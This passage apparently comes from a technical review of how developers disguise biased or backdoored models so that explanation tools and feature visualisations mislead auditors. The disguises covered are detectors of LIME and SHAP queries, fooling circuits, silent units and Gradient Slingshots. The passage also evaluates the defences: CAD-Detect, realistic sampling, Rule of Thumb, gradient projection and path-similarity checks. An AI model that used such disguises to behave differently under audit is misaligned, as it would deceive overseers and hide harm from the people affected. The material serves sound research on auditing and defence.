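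The disguise worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied LIME's neighbourhood size and distance measure and the number of reference records that SHAP used, so changing these settings gave no protection. Models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, which is a reason to run both. But models disguised against SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too, so agreement between the two does not rule out a disguise.

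### Scoring how unusual a decision is

A disguised model changes its rule when a record looks artificial, so its decisions on altered records often conflict with its decisions on similar real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer's defence relies on these conflicts. The auditor needs a set of real records and must be able to query the model, but sees only its final decisions.

The auditor first obtains the model's decisions on the real reference records. For any other record, the method finds the $k$ most similar reference records, with $k = 15$ in the experiments. It divides these neighbours into those with the same decision as the new record and those with a different one, and summarises the distance to each group as $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$. An empty group counts as infinitely far away. The score is

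$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}},$$

and a low score means an unusual decision. Suppose a lender's model approves an application, and the distance is 1 to approved neighbours and 3 to rejected ones. The score is 0.75. If the model had rejected the same application, the score would have been 0.25. If it had approved this application and rejected all 15 neighbours, the score would have been 0.

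The summary distance can be a mean, a median or the distance to the farthest neighbour in each group. Carmichael and Scheirer used the farthest neighbour in their main experiments, but this distance does not reflect how many neighbours a group contains. If the model rejected 14 neighbours, the farthest at distance 3, and approved one at distance 2, an approval scores 0.6 and a rejection 0.4, although most similar applicants were rejected. The score is therefore most reliable where all the neighbours have the same decision. They also tried other summaries on one dataset. The nearest neighbour in each group separated disguised from undisguised models best, though the differences were small.

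### CAD-Detect: testing the model as a whole

CAD-Detect uses these scores to decide whether a model is disguised. The auditor sets aside a tenth of the real records, and the explainer produces altered versions of them. The method scores the model's decisions on the real records and on the altered ones. It then plots, for each set, the share of scores below each possible value, and subtracts the area under the curve for real records from the area under the curve for altered records. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under such a curve is one minus the average score, so the difference is

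$$\Delta = \bar s_{\text{real}} - \bar s_{\text{altered}}.$$

If real records average 0.90 and altered ones 0.65, $\Delta$ is 0.25. The method flags the model if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested CAD-Detect on COMPAS, German Credit and Communities and Crime, which describes crime in 1,994 American communities. The table gives $\Delta$ averaged over ten trials. Where it gives two figures for disguised models, the first is for a harmless classifier that used one random feature and the second is for one that used two.

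| Dataset | LIME, undisguised | LIME, disguised | SHAP, undisguised | SHAP, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

They report that CAD-Detect caught every disguised model without a false alarm for any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 with SHAP, or from 0.11 to 0.12 with LIME. The range is narrower with LIME because its altered records are less realistic. Even an undisguised model's decisions on them often differ from its decisions on the nearest real records, so its $\Delta$ is well above zero.

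For LIME, the scores of the undisguised COMPAS model and the disguised Communities and Crime models differ by only 0.01, which is also the standard deviation of each score across trials. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the COMPAS model in roughly three trials out of ten. An auditor could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each dataset, but would then need undisguised models trained on the same data.

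The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because the experiments included only three undisguised models for each explainer. With no false alarms in three cases, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The thresholds were chosen from the same experiments, with knowledge of which models were disguised. The classifiers also followed simple rules about one or two features. A large neural network can behave erratically on off-distribution inputs even if nobody has disguised it, and might have a much higher $\Delta$.

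CAD-Detect does not need many queries. On COMPAS, its results varied little once it used more than 1,000 altered records, and the score worked nearly as well with 10% of the reference records. Fewer queries also make the audit harder to notice. The developer might still recognise it from a run of similar queries, so Carmichael and Scheirer recommend mixing queries about different people.

Carmichael and Scheirer did not test an attacker who knows about CAD-Detect, and they exclude models that disguise their answers only occasionally. Because $\Delta$ compares averages, a model that disguises a quarter of its answers raises it only about a quarter as much as one that disguises all of them. They cite earlier work that found infrequent manipulation hard to detect.

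### CAD-Defend: discarding suspicious answers

CAD-Defend tries to recover a correct explanation from a disguised model. It scores the model's answer to each altered record, discards answers that score below a threshold, and generates more records until the explainer has enough answers. LIME or SHAP then runs as usual on the remaining answers. The threshold in the experiments was 0.75, so CAD-Defend kept an answer only if neighbours with a different decision were at least three times as far away as those with the same decision.

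This filter can also remove genuine answers. If a lender rejects everyone with debts above a limit, applications close to the limit have both approved and rejected neighbours, so many of them score too low to pass. The explainer then has to estimate the effect of debt from applications further from the limit.

In the experiments, CAD-Defend mostly did little harm to the explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how highly explanations ranked the features that the model used. For LIME on COMPAS, this measure was 0.31 for the undisguised model and 0.10 for the one disguised with two random features, and CAD-Defend restored it to 0.31. On German Credit, the disguise lowered it from 0.27 to 0.18, and CAD-Defend restored it to 0.27. But for an undisguised model on Communities and Crime, CAD-Defend lowered the measure for LIME from 0.21 to 0.16. With one of the disguised models on that dataset,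 the defence moved the sensitive feature into second place more often but did not return it to first.

Carmichael and Scheirer also report that explanations from CAD-Defend differed little from those of undisguised models, with mean squared differences between 0.00 and 0.05. These figures are weaker evidence for the defence than the restored rankings, because the measure averages over all features, most of which matter little. In the example from Slack and colleagues, where a coefficient of 0.42 moved from race to a random feature, the mean squared difference over ten features would be only about 0.035.

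### Sending only realistic records

The developer's detector makes more mistakes if altered records resemble real ones. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Chua and colleagues, 2020) proposed CTGAN-LIME, which replaces LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator produces artificial records and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, so the generator learns to make them more realistic.

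To explain a decision, CTGAN-LIME gives the generator the record's categories, such as sex or type of crime, so that it produces broadly similar records. The discriminator then removes the least realistic ones. CTGAN-LIME runs the model on the rest and fits a linear explanation to the outputs, as LIME does.

Saito and colleagues tested CTGAN-LIME against two attackers. One built the disguise to detect ordinary LIME queries, while the other had the defender's generator and built the disguise to detect the records it produced. The table shows how often explanations ranked the sensitive feature first, or in the top ten for Communities and Crime, which has 100 features. The CTGAN-LIME figures include the discriminator's filter, and the LIME figures are for the attacker without the generator.

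| Dataset and rank of sensitive feature | LIME | CTGAN-LIME, attacker without generator | CTGAN-LIME, attacker with generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, first | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit, first | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime, first | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Communities and Crime, top ten | 9.2% | 84.0% | 83.2% |

The attacker with the generator is properly adaptive, and few defences of explanations have been tested against such an attacker. Against it, CTGAN-LIME remained useful on COMPAS, but its success rate on German Credit fell by more than half. It still ranked gender first in 28.8% of the German Credit explanations, compared with the 11% expected from a random ranking of nine features. An auditor who examines hundreds of decisions could notice that difference, but an applicant who receives a single explanation would probably be misled.

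The filter mattered most on Communities and Crime. Without it, the sensitive feature reached the top ten in only 10.8% of explanations when the attacker had the generator. Saito and colleagues describe this attacker as training on the generator's records and do not mention filtered ones, so an attacker trained on filtered records might do more damage. They also give no results for undisguised biased models, so it is unclear whether the disguise or CTGAN-LIME itself kept the sensitive feature from ranking first more often on Communities and Crime.

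An explainer that uses only realistic records cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. If everyone in one postcode belongs to the same ethnic group and everyone elsewhere belongs to another, no realistic query can change ethnicity without changing the postcode too, so the explainer cannot determine which of them the model uses. The noise in LIME's records makes them easy to recognise, but it also lets LIME separate such features.

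Carmichael and Scheirer describe three other methods that limit queries to more plausible records. Neighborhood SHAP takes its reference values from similar records, EMaP alters records along directions that better preserve the shape of the data, and CLIME uses constraints written by an expert. All three weakened the disguise, though CLIME works only with discrete data. Whoever computes the explanation could also bias any version of SHAP through their choice of reference records.

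A newer proposal, *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025), keeps the unrealistic queries and multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They chose this combination because LIME resists disguises with inaccurate detectors but fails abruptly against accurate ones, whereas SHAP weakens gradually as detectors improve. On COMPAS, SHLIME identified race more than 80% of the time until the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, reached about 0.75, and then its performance declined more gradually than LIME's.

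Multiplying the two scores seems a poor choice for an auditor looking for a hidden feature, because a score near zero from either method brings the product close to zero. Suppose a disguise fools LIME but not SHAP. Race might score 0 with LIME and 0.40 with SHAP, while a random feature scores 0.42 and 0.01. The products are 0 and 0.0042, so SHLIME ranks the random feature above race, even though SHAP alone ranked them correctly. Chauhan and colleagues used detectors designed for LIME or SHAP, and acknowledge that they cannot compare the methods fairly without one designed for SHLIME.

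### Explaining decisions the model has already made

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid altered records altogether. Their method uses only the model's existing decisions on real records, and measures how well each feature predicts them. If $C(x)$ is the model's output for record $x$, the method looks for one function $f_j$ per feature and a constant $G$ such that

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(G + \sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j)\Big)$$

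for every subset $J$ of the features. $F$ leaves numerical outputs unchanged and converts the sum into a probability when the output is a class. Training hides a random selection of features at each step, so the functions have to give a reasonable estimate from whatever information remains. The importance of feature $j$ for one person is then $f_j(x_j)$.

Suppose gender is the only feature, and a lender approves 90% of men and 10% of women, with equal numbers of each. When gender is hidden, the best estimate is a 50% chance of approval. $F$ converts a sum of 0 into 50%, so $G$ is 0. Gender is then worth about +2.2 for a man and −2.2 for a woman, because $F$ converts those sums into 90% and 10%.

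Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments testing Rule of Thumb on disguised models for credit scoring and criminal justice. It ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment, and in six experiments it did so in every explanation. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5% of explanations, with one exception. Rule of Thumb used only real records, and the biased classifier made the decisions on those, so the disguise could not work.

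Rule of Thumb also protects against other manipulations, because it depends only on the model's outputs for the records in the audit. Two models with the same outputs on those records receive the same explanations, apart from random variation in fitting. A developer therefore cannot alter the explanations by changing only the model's gradients or its behaviour on artificial inputs. The auditor can also use decisions the model made before the audit began, when the developer had less reason to alter them.

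The same property prevents Rule of Thumb from showing how a model reaches its decisions, because a feature can predict decisions without influencing them. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with a high income and −1 for the rest, and gender, also coded as 1 or −1, has a correlation of 0.8 with income. If both features are evenly split and training shows each half the time, the functions that minimise the squared error give income a weight of 0.81 and gender a weight of 0.48. Although the model never uses gender, gender receives a weight because it helps predict income when income is hidden.

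A feature can also influence decisions without predicting them on its own. Suppose a lender approves men and rejects women in one region and does the opposite in another, with equal numbers in each group. Neither gender nor region alone predicts the outcome, so Rule of Thumb gives both a weight of zero. SHAP would divide the credit equally between them.

Rawal and colleagues' disguised models do not test either weakness. The sensitive feature alone decided the outcome, and the misleading features were simulated, so the feature that best predicted the decisions was also the one the model used. If a lender's model has dozens of correlated features, Rule of Thumb gives evidence about who gets rejected but cannot establish that the model uses race or gender, for the reason Popoola and Sheppard gave about observed inputs and outputs.

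Rule of Thumb is still valuable where an auditor cannot submit queries. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings with data collected from its website. To use SHAP, they first had to train a substitute model that imitated the rankings, and substitutes of similar accuracy gave different explanations. Rule of Thumb used the rankings themselves. It also identified an important factor that the substitutes' explanations had missed, namely whether Amazon was the seller.

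### Projecting gradients onto directions in the data

Gradient explanations don't send altered records to the model, but a developer can manipulate them in a similar way by changing the model where there are no data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* showed how freely a developer can change a model outside the surface where real data lie. Its proposed defence removes the part of an attribution at right angles to that surface and keeps the part along it.

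At a record $x$, let the columns of a matrix $T$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span all the ways real data can vary near $x$. The projected attribution is

$$\hat g(f,x) = T\,T^\top g(f,x).$$

The product $T^\top g$ measures how much of the attribution points in each direction, and multiplying by $T$ turns these amounts back into feature scores.

In the earlier example, $f = x_1$ and $f' = x_1 + 5x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every real record. Real data therefore vary only in $x_1$, so $T$ is the single column $(1, 0)^\top$. The plain gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$, but after projection both are $(1, 0)$. Any two models that agree exactly on the data surface have the same projected gradients there, because moving along the surface changes their outputs by the same amount. Their gradients can differ only at right angles to the surface. The paper reports that the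 projection made existing explanation methods significantly more robust.

The auditor has to estimate $T$, for example by finding the nearest real records and calculating the main directions in which they differ. Errors in this estimate leave part of the manipulation in the explanation. If an estimated direction is tilted 5 degrees out of the surface, the slope measured along it includes about 9% of the hidden slope. When the true slope is 1, a hidden slope of 5 adds about 0.4 to the measured slope, and a hidden slope of 50 adds more than 4.

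Estimating the directions accurately takes a lot of data. With 80 neighbouring photographs, the estimate can contain at most 80 directions, while a standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values. The projection would discard any part of an unmanipulated heatmap that lay outside those directions. Projection also makes little sense for categorical features such as gender or type of loan, because their values don't vary smoothly.

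Projection does not remove manipulations that run along the data surface. For example, if real records vary in $x$, the earlier ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ keeps its full slope after projection. The guarantee requires the models to agree exactly, but a manipulated model usually only has to agree closely enough to pass a test of its predictions. Smoothing over realistic inputs might average such ripples away, since they rise and fall over very short distances.

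### When the manipulation affects real inputs too

CAD-Detect and CAD-Defend check for a conflict between a model's answers to real and artificial inputs, while realistic sampling and projection reduce the influence of inputs unlike the data. If a developer manipulates the model's explanations on real inputs, there may be no such conflict. A low $\Delta$ is therefore evidence against a hidden switch like the one Slack and colleagues built, but not against manipulation in general. For example, the classifiers that Dimanov and colleagues retrained had no such switch, yet their explanations for a sensitive feature changed under all six methods.

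Kumar and Kasyap (2027) report in *Crushing the Evidence*, a preprint from August 2026, that CAD-Detect failed to detect models manipulated on real inputs in tests on four tabular datasets.

An auditor who finds no sign of a switch can still examine the model's decisions on real people. To remove a difference in approval rates between men and women, a developer must change which applicants the model approves. Comparing outcomes by group, or applying Rule of Thumb to recorded decisions, can therefore reveal a disparity that manipulated attributions hide, provided the records are genuine. These checks cannot reveal what the model would do in cases that have not yet occurred, so they would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the records.

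## Comparing how a network processes visualisations and natural images

A feature visualisation starts as random noise and ends as a synthetic picture, and it doesn't look like a photograph at any step. A developer can therefore build a network that recognises the inputs used for feature visualisation and handles them differently, as Slack and colleagues did with LIME and SHAP. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such networks and proposed a check that compares, layer by layer, how a network processes visualisations and photographs.

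### A unit with two behaviours

Geirhos and colleagues add a new unit and a small classifier to Inception-V1, an image network with one output unit for each ImageNet class. The classifier distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. Suppose one output unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. The new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is synthetic. Visualising the new unit by gradient ascent therefore produces an image of a doughnut, although the unit responds only to feathers in photographs.

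Geirhos and colleagues call this a fooling circuit. They built one for every unit in the last layer, so that visualising any class produced the visualisation of a different class. Top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. That is a net loss of about 200 correct classifications among the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The loss is small because the circuit's classifier was right on 99.49% of held-out images. They also proved that a network with such a unit exists whenever the photographs and the images produced during optimisation do not overlap.

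Their second method uses silent units, which stay at zero for every photograph in the training set. Synthetic images almost always activate units about ten times as strongly as photographs do, according to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). A silent unit activates only at those high levels, and it then determines the visualisation. In a ResNet-50, the method gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the validation accuracy.

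Simple precautions did not stop the manipulation. The classifier remained just as accurate when the researchers switched off the random shifts, rotations and rescalings that visualisation software normally applies. Silent units still controlled the result when the optimisation started from a photograph instead of noise. Both methods also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where silent units reduced accuracy by only 0.14 points. Testing predictions on photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes would not have exposed the manipulation either, because the network with fooling circuits gave the same prediction as the original 98.62% of the time, and the one with silent units always did.

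### Scoring the similarity of two paths

Photographs and visualisations take different routes to the manipulated unit, and the check measures how different those routes are. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to units in the last layer, because the class that each of these should respond to is known. For one class, the check works as follows:

1. Collect photographs of the class that the network classifies correctly, photographs of other classes, and several visualisations of the class's unit.
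2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
3. For each layer, calculate the Spearman correlation between the activations for pairs of images. Average it over pairs of same-class photographs ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs of photographs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of one visualisation and one photograph of its class ($r_{\text{vis}}$).
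4. Rescale the result so that same-class photographs score 1 and different-class photographs score 0:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}} .$$

For example, if the correlations in one layer are 0.50 for same-class photographs, 0.20 for different-class photographs and 0.23 for the visualisation, the score is 0.03/0.30 = 0.1. In that layer, a visualisation of a cat is only slightly more similar to cat photographs than an aeroplane photograph is.

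Spearman correlation is a rank correlation, like the one used earlier to compare explanations. It ignores the size of the activations, which is useful because visualisations activate units very strongly. Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern with two other similarity measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity.

The rescaling becomes unstable when the correlations for same-class and different-class photographs are almost equal. If they differ by 0.01, an error of 0.005 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ changes the score by 0.5. In the example above, the same error would change the score by less than 0.02. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the difference was below 0.01.

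The check also takes a lot of computation. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 values. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of images in the validation set would take about 1,800 years, so they used ten random classes, ten visualisations per class and a sample of the pairs.

### Unmanipulated networks fail too

Geirhos and colleagues report the check only for an unmanipulated Inception-V1. In the first two thirds of the layers, the network processed visualisations and photographs of the same class about as similarly as it processed photographs of unrelated classes. Similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

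*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the comparison on the same architecture, using 50 classes and Pearson correlation, and conventional visualisations again had low similarity to photographs. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the original ten classes. However, both sets of results come from one architecture, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

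Visualisations might score low only because any unfamiliar image would. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two photograph baselines with other datasets, including one containing only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. A weakness of this control is that it compares the unfamiliar photographs with each other rather than with ImageNet photographs, and unusual images can be alike and still differ from ordinary ones.

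Some of the difference may also arise because visualisations leave out background that photographs include. Photographs of aeroplanes usually contain sky, which makes their activations more similar to each other even if the aeroplane unit ignores sky. A visualisation without sky lacks that similarity. Layout may also matter, because the correlation compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has one value for each of 64 patterns at each of 12,544 positions. A visualisation that repeats a feather across the whole image can activate the same patterns as a photograph of one feather, but in different places. Averaging each pattern over all positions before calculating the correlation would show how much layout contributes.

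Whatever the cause, a low score alone is not evidence of tampering. If an auditor flagged every network that scored below 0.2 in its middle layers, the false alarm rate for networks like this one would be close to 100%.

The check is more promising in the last third of the layers, because unmanipulated visualisations score higher there. In the feather example, the fooling circuit leaves the layers before it unchanged, so they should respond to the visualisation as they would to any synthetic image of a doughnut. The later layers should therefore process it more like photographs of doughnuts than photographs of feathers. This is an inference, because Geirhos and colleagues do not report running the check on their manipulated networks, and no detection rate seems to have been published.

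If the visualisation for an output unit labelled "feather" shows a doughnut, an auditor could see the mismatch without this check. The check would be more useful when the substitution is hard to see, such as between two similar breeds of dog, but it is also weaker there. Suppose photographs of the two breeds have a correlation of 0.45 with each other, while the averages for same-class and different-class photographs are 0.50 and 0.20. On a scale where the different-class average is 0 and the same-class average is 1, photographs of the wrong breed would score 0.83. An auditor would therefore have to compare the visualisation with each plausible class separately, instead of using an average over unrelated classes.

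Hidden units are even harder to check, because they have no labels for choosing which photographs to compare. The auditor could use the unit's top-activating examples, but the check would then depend on those examples being representative of what the unit does.

### What a reference network would add

An auditor can interpret a score better by comparing it with scores from networks known not to have been manipulated. These should have the same architecture and similar training data, and the auditor should use the same photographs and visualisation settings for every network. Suppose ten such networks average 0.70 in the last third of their layers, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A suspect network that scores 0.15 there is almost seven standard deviations below the average. In the middle layers, where unmanipulated networks might average 0.05, a score of 0.15 would be unremarkable.

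The auditor needs several reference networks, because a single one doesn't show how much honest scores vary. Checking many layers also risks false alarms. If the auditor flags a network whenever any of its 138 layers scores in the lowest 5% for honest networks, and the layers are independent, an honest network has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The problem would be less severe in practice because neighbouring layers have similar scores, but the auditor should still choose one summary score in advance, such as the average over the last third of the layers.

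Obtaining the reference networks may be the hardest part. A regulator might not have the developer's training data, and training several large networks is expensive. If the developer started from a public network, the auditor can use that as a reference, but retraining for a new task changes the later layers even without manipulation. The auditor can also compare the visualisations of corresponding units in the two networks. If a unit's visualisation has changed completely but its response to photographs has not, this is more specific evidence of manipulation than a low similarity score.

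### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable visualisation. They give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field. The network would process this image much like a photograph of a cow, so the visualisation would pass the check, even though it could lead a viewer to conclude wrongly that the unit detects cows.

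Top-activating examples are a simpler case of the same limitation. They pass the check because they are photographs, and the network processes them like other photographs. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that a developer can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most, so the examples can still misrepresent what the unit usually does.

The check can also miss a small component, because the correlation gives every value in a layer the same weight. Suppose 1,000 units have the same rank order for a photograph and a visualisation, except that one unit ranks last for the photograph and first for the visualisation. The correlation falls only from 1 to 0.994, even if that unit is a switch that determines the visualisation and the two images therefore take different routes through the network.

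Similar activations also do not prove that the target unit depends on the same parts of the network for both kinds of image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a study of attribution methods, uses similarity scores to measure how well activations match in each layer, and separately intervenes on the network to test whether the output depends on the same units. An auditor could adapt the intervention by switching off the units that matter most for photographs of feathers. If the feather unit then stopped responding to photographs but responded to its visualisation as strongly as before, the two responses would depend on different units. This version is untested, and unmanipulated networks might show the same difference to some degree.

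High scores in the last layers deserve particular caution. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images made by adding a few optimised marks to a white canvas. A network's final representation of such an image can be very similar to that of a real target image, although people do not see the target in it. When the researchers gradually blended the optimised image into the real one, similarity often fell sharply before it recovered. This suggests that the optimised image produced a similar representation in a different way, rather than by being a faint version of the real image.

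Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses about a network, not to confirm them, and combining the visualisations with other evidence such as dataset images.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better visualisation method could solve the problem. A unit is a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an activation. Feature visualisation looks for the image $x_{\max}$ with the highest activation, and researchers sometimes also look for the image $x_{\min}$ with the lowest. Suppose an auditor knows exactly both images and their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Their theorems concern how well the auditor can predict $f(x)$ for other images.

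Guessing the midpoint, $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$, is wrong by at most half the range. The main theorem is that, for most kinds of function, no rule for interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof uses two functions with the same visualisation. Both take a single input between 0 and 1, and both have their lowest activation, 0, at $x = 0$ and their highest, 1, at $x = 1$. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction at that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A neural network can represent both functions exactly, so knowing that $f$ comes from a neural network doesn't help.

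The table shows what an auditor can predict from the visualisation, depending on what else the auditor knows about the function. "No" means that the prediction is not guaranteed to be right, although it may be.

| What the auditor knows about $f$ | Exact value of $f(x)$ | Approximate value | Whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
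| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (never curves downwards) | No | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No | No |
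| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a linear function can be ambiguous if it has two inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both reach their minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$. At $(1, 1)$, however, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

A limit on the slope helps only if it is strict. In the one-input example, a slope limit of 1 allows only a straight line from 0 to 1, so the auditor knows the whole function. A limit of 2 allows both functions in the proof, so the auditor must again guess the midpoint. Adversarial training tends to make a network's output change more gradually, but the manipulated ResNet-50 described above shows that ordinary adversarial training does not make it gradual enough.

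These worst-case results show that for every unit, another possible unit has the same visualisation but behaves differently. They don't show how often training produces misleading units by accident. They are therefore compatible with the experiments in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, in which people used visualisations to predict which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly and did better than chance. Visualisations can be informative about units in ordinary networks without guaranteeing how a particular unit behaves.

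The worst case matters more for an auditor facing a dishonest developer, because the developer can build the misleading unit deliberately. The theorems apply to an auditor who has only the extreme images and their activations. The path-similarity check also uses the network's response to photographs, so the theorems do not rule out detection.

### Newer methods and adaptive attackers

Newer visualisation methods are designed to keep synthetic images closer to real ones, which might raise their scores. MACO, introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), describes an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at a level typical of photographs and optimises only how the waves line up. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that such hand-designed constraints may introduce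 biases, and proposes another method, EnergyDPS.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises a synthetic image so that its activations resemble those of real images. For each pattern that a layer detects, VITAL sorts the activations across the synthetic image, compares them with the average sorted activations for a set of photographs, and adjusts the image to reduce the difference. A ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. A separate network, CLIP, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images and 12.9% of MACO's. In addition, 58 participants found VITAL's images easier to interpret.

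None of these measures compares the paths that visualisations and photographs take through the network, and there seem to be no published path-similarity scores for MACO or VITAL. VITAL would probably score higher than older methods because it matches activations in several layers. It might not score 1, because it sorts the activations and so discards the positions that the correlation compares.

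*Feature Accentuation* reports path similarity for its own method, which starts from a photograph and increases the chosen unit's activation while penalising departures from the photograph's activations in an early layer. The researchers made 1,751 images this way and compared each with photographs of the same class, excluding its starting photograph. With a moderate penalty, the images were on average more similar to the photographs than the photographs were to one another, so they would score above 1 on the rescaled measure. A very strong penalty kept similarity high in early layers but reduced it in later ones.

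This shows that optimisation can raise the score, though in this case the designers of an honest method raised it. When a method optimises for similar activations, a high score mainly confirms that the optimisation worked and is weaker evidence that the image shows what the unit normally responds to.

No published study appears to have tested the check against an adaptive attacker, so any judgement about one is an inference. An attacker could probably pass a test based on conventional visualisations without much difficulty. Honest scores are already near zero in the first two thirds of the network, so the attacker has nothing to imitate there. In the later layers, the attacker could change the weights so that visualisations and photographs produce similar activations. The nearly blank images suggest that a picture can produce activations similar to those of photographs without looking natural,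 even in an unaltered network. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) shows that a developer can change visualisations without adding components, but leaves the effect on internal activations for further study.

Visualisations that stay close to photographs might make the attacker's task harder, because a classifier would have more trouble telling them apart from natural images, as with the realistic records of CTGAN-LIME. Starting the optimisation from a photograph is not enough, since silent units still worked after that change. The penalty in *Feature Accentuation* is a stronger restriction, but nobody seems to have tested it on a manipulated network. It also limits what the auditor can learn, because a strong enough penalty makes the optimisation return the original photograph.

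Geirhos and colleagues expect a similar contest over silent units. These units have no effect until activations rise above the level that photographs produce, so an auditor could stop the optimisation before that point, but a developer who knew this could adapt the manipulation. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* reports that, even without an attacker, stopping early produced images that had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

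## Checking feature visualisations against real images and fresh optimisation runs

A simpler check uses activations from only the unit in question, rather than from every layer as the path-similarity check does. The auditor checks whether the photographs that activate the unit most show the same thing as its visualisation. If the photographs show rifles and the visualisation shows a penguin, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

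Photographs are a sensible reference because people learn more from them than from feature visualisations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, participants picked which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing example photographs and 82% after seeing visualisations. The task was fairly easy, because one photograph activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. Nobody had tampered with the network, so the result does not show that photographs are hard to manipulate.

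### What Gradient Slingshots changes and what it preserves

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* proposes this check against an attack it also introduces. Visualisation software usually starts from faint random noise with an average of zero, so a developer knows roughly where an auditor's optimisation will begin. The attack retrains the network so that the response of the unit being visualised rises all the way from that region to an image the developer has chosen. The training also penalises changes in the network's responses to real photographs. Unlike fooling circuits and silent units, the attack leaves no altered components in the network's structure for an auditor to find.

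In idealised form, if $f$ is the unit's original response and $M$ is the set of inputs through which the optimisation passes, the manipulated response is

$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } x \in M,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $g$ peaks at the chosen image. The check works if real photographs lie outside $M$.

Suppose an input is a single number $x$, photographs lie between 4 and 10, and the unmanipulated response is $x$. Gradient ascent from 0 climbs to 10, which is also the photograph with the highest activation. Now suppose a manipulation changes the response below 3 to $6.2 - 0.05(x+5)^2$, which meets the original response at 3 and peaks at −5. Ascent from 0 then ends at −5. The photographs keep their activations and the one at 10 still has the highest, so the visualisation no longer matches the top photograph.

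The false peak in this example is 6.2, lower than the activation of the best photograph. Gradient ascent stops at the local peak it reaches from its starting point, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. An auditor could also compare the visualisation's activation with those of the top photographs. Ordinary visualisations activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so a lower value would be unusual. Nobody seems to have tested this check, and a developer could evade it by raising the false peak.

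### The detection test

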